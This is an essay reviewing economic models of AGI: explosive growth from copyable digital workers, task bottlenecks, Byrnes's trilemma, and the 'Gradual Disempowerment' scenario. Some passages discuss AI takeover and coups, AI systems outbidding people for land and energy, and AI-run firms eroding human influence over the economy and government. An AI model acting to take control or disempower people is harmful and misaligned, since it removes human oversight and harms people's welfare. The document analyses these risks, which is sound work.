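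Suppose a digital worker costs $15,000 to build and produces goods worth $75,000 a year. If its owner invests a fifth of that in new workers, each worker pays for one more every year, so the digital workforce doubles annually. Growth is slower in Erdil and Besiroglu's model because the workers also need buildings and machines. But with the same cost and investment rate, the economy still grows by about 30 per cent a year without any new inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth above this rate "explosive".

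The $15,000 comes from the price of computer chips and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. If the brain does ten times that much, a worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years.

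Doubling the number of workers and machines should roughly double output even without new ideas, and the extra researchers will produce new ideas that raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling all the inputs eventually multiplies output by about 2.5, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The larger output pays for still more workers, so the growth rate keeps rising. The equations make output infinite on a particular date, so they must stop being accurate before then. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

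In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In his model, machines take over all the work that is essential for growth, though people may keep some of the rest. Output then grows with computing power, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. For example, if the computing power needed to do a shop assistant's job could earn $5 an hour elsewhere, the assistant's wage would end up near $5 an hour.

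### One task that only people can do

These results change if a single essential task still needs a person. Suppose a firm's product takes one hour of work on each of ten tasks, and AI starts doing nine of them instantly and for free. The staff can now spend all their time on the tenth, so the firm produces ten times as much. After that, improving the AI doesn't raise output further, because the nine tasks are already instant and free. If the staff get 0.5 per cent better at the tenth task each year, output per person grows by 0.5 per cent a year.

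Most production is less rigid, since firms can use more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 in the example above and higher when substitution is easier. If people keep a fraction f of equally important tasks, the others become free, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain, output can rise by a factor of at most

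f^(−1/(1−σ))

for σ below 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Limit if people keep 10% of tasks | Limit if people keep 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 720 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.75 | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold case to argue that growth could be explosive even if people keep a tenth of all tasks. Whether it would be explosive depends on how long the increase takes. A hundredfold increase requires growth of about 30 per cent a year if it takes 17 years, but less than 5 per cent a year if it takes a century.

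Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, get much smaller numbers from similar reasoning. If AI did everything that software now does, infinitely well, US output would rise by about 2 per cent. If it did half of all paid work infinitely well, output would rise by 18 per cent, assuming that σ is 0.3. Both estimates hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over don't move to other jobs. If they all moved and were equally productive there, output in the second case would rise by nearly 80 per cent.

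They also simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has across American business, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than the past trend would give. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

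Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in this model is specific to AI. The model has no digital workers, and companies can't direct their research at the tasks holding them back, although they would have every reason to. It also treats all ideas alike, so AI can't speed up its own improvement in particular. These are good criticisms, but digital workers would remove the last bottleneck only if they could do the last task. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether "AGI" means a system that can do 97 per cent of tasks or all of them.

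*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the same limit in AI research. If AI systems become cheaper to run but can't do new kinds of tasks, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold back progress. If they learn new kinds of tasks but don't become cheaper to run, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which isn't enough for exponential growth. In this model, AI progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems both become cheaper to run and learn new kinds of tasks.

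History gives the bottleneck view some support. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, recalls that Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones also notes that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Yet average income in the United States has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. But people still had to decide what to compute and what to do with the answers, and AGI is supposed to make those decisions too.

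### New companies and inventors

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025) defines AGI as a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies, doing research and working in teams. This is close to the control definition, but it includes the robots and electricity as well as the algorithm.

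He then asks what would happen to the price of this package, assuming free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover (assumptions he considers highly dubious). Two well-supported economic principles give opposite answers. One is that more workers don't run out of things to do, because people find new uses for labour. AGI would find new uses for itself too, so its price should stay high. The other is that when demand rises for a manufactured product, as AGI would be, companies build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price should fall.

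Byrnes guesses that the computing and electricity to run an AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour. If an AGI could earn $20 an hour, each hour of its work would pay for 200 more. Manufacturers would therefore expand as fast as they could, while the AGIs they had already made kept finding profitable things to do. Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. This contradicts a third principle, that economies never grow so fast. He calls the problem a trilemma because the three principles can't all be true of AGI.

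A commenter replied that the price depends on whether supply or demand shifts more, which could differ between markets. Some people who lost their jobs might find better ones, while others would find only worse ones. Byrnes answered that supply and demand would both keep growing, without settling, until solar cells and factories covered the Earth, so anyone predicting the price needed an argument about which would grow faster. Another commenter pointed out that low unemployment wouldn't prove that people were doing well, because with 100 AI workers for every person, unemployment could be 1 per cent with every human out of work.

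A commenter on Byrnes's later post on the subject, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, argued that economists leave out AI that starts companies or launches coups because they don't expect AI to be able or inclined to do so, not because they confuse it with ordinary machines. The commenter quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly an increase in capital and partly an increase in productivity, and that none of these describes it well alone. If the commenter is right, Byrnes and many economists are predicting the effects of different systems. An economist commenting on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* gave another reason: journal reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so papers that make small changes to existing models are much easier to publish.

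The trilemma shows that at least one familiar principle must fail, but not how quickly. Byrnes illustrates the second principle with socks, whose price would return to normal after a jump in demand because there is plenty of cotton. A chip factory needs many things that may be harder to get, including specialized machines, electricity and permission to build. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, as in Byrnes's argument, growth becomes explosive once machines can do every task. But in their slower simulation, the next 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do every task or some tasks always need people.

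### Defining AI by its effect alone

Someone interested only in the effect on society could instead forecast "transformative AI", defined in the first section as AI that causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Transformative AI could be one system or thousands of narrow ones, with or without goals.

Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth could provide an exact test. World output in one year must be more than 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 84 the next year, that 40 per cent growth wouldn't count.

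This approach also covers systems that other definitions leave out. Jones warns that bottlenecks delay AI's benefits but may bring some of its dangers sooner, because breaking one part of a system can make the whole system fail. A program that was superhuman only at finding software flaws could help someone attack the financial system, even though it couldn't run a shop.

The disadvantage is that people can't use the definition to tell beforehand which system to watch because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, nobody knows on the day of a release what the system will transform. Even if growth later reached 30 per cent, it might be hard to say whether one model, cheap robots or a change in the law was responsible.

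### Losing influence when nobody steers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a change that could be as large as an AI takeover without any system trying to take over. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't function without human work. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. It would have less reason to if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

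The process could be ordinary. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments does better than one that waits for a manager's approval, so its rivals have to let AI choose too. As people lose their wages, they have less to spend, and businesses respond less to what they want. Companies that benefit use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to keep humans in those jobs.

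Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. Consumer spending is now about 70 per cent of US output. If output grew tenfold while that share fell to 14 per cent, people would have twice as much to spend, but 86 per cent of the economy would serve other purposes.

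A control definition would probably miss the combined effect of many AIs if testers applied it to one system at a time. For example, a thousand shops might each be run by an AI that does exactly what its owner asks. Each AI tries to increase its own shop's profit, and none is trying to make customers poorer or less influential. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, because a rival would take its customers, but removing all of them would change a great deal. Treating the whole economy as a single system doesn't solve the problem, because the economy has no agreed goal and no single algorithm is responsible for the outcome.

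Applying the causal test from the third section to society instead of a machine could help. An agent changes its behaviour when its actions start having different effects. Similarly, if people still have influence, the economy and government should respond when people want something different. If voters or customers changed their minds and hardly anything else changed, they would have lost influence, whether or not an AI had gained control.

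Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario underestimates people, because its feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people who felt threatened would organize, and the resulting conflict might slow AI down, reverse its spread or send countries in different directions. He also expects some of the largest disruptions to come before the technology does, because people act on what they expect, just as a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing.

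He is right that opposition could change the outcome, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider it. They argue that strikes and boycotts become less effective as machines replace workers and people have less to spend. Opposition should therefore work best while employers still need people.

### Telling the models apart

Total output is a poor early indicator because very different futures can have similar growth rates for decades, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. Growth above 6 per cent by 2030 would be strong evidence for a faster path, but 2 per cent growth wouldn't rule out a faster path later. The three models' predictions differ more clearly about what will happen inside firms and particular jobs.

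| | Technology people adopt | Labour that can be copied | New actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is assumed to be | Tools under human direction | Systems that can do most or all paid tasks | Systems that found and run companies |
| What limits the pace | How fast people and institutions change | The cost of computing and any tasks only people can do | How fast AI can build chips, robots and factories |
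| Early sign | Earnings rise years after use does, as firms reorganize | Output rises with computing power, and pay falls in fully automated jobs | Companies without human managers take customers from those with them |

Software is a good place to look because AI has already changed coding so much. Researchers could compare established companies with new ones that have used AI from the start. If the new companies release far more software for the same amount of code, the older ones were probably slow to reorganize. If both get stuck at the same step, such as checking the code, the problem is a task that AI can't yet do well enough. And if AI systems begin choosing what to build, finding customers and using the profits to start other businesses, Byrnes's model will be much more plausible. Andon Market isn't an example of this, because its founders provided the money, the lease and the goal.

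Pay is another useful sign. Jones expects wages to rise in jobs where AI does most of the tasks but people must still do the rest, such as radiology, and to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber. If pay began to fall in many jobs of the first kind, AI would probably be taking over the remaining human tasks.

The share of income that goes to workers could reveal a gradual loss of influence under any of the three models. Kulveit and colleagues say that this share is about 60 per cent of US output and has been stable for over a century. But in Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, it fell from 67 per cent in 2000 to 58 per cent in 2023. Most of that fall came before firms had much use for language models, so a further fall wouldn't necessarily be due to AI.
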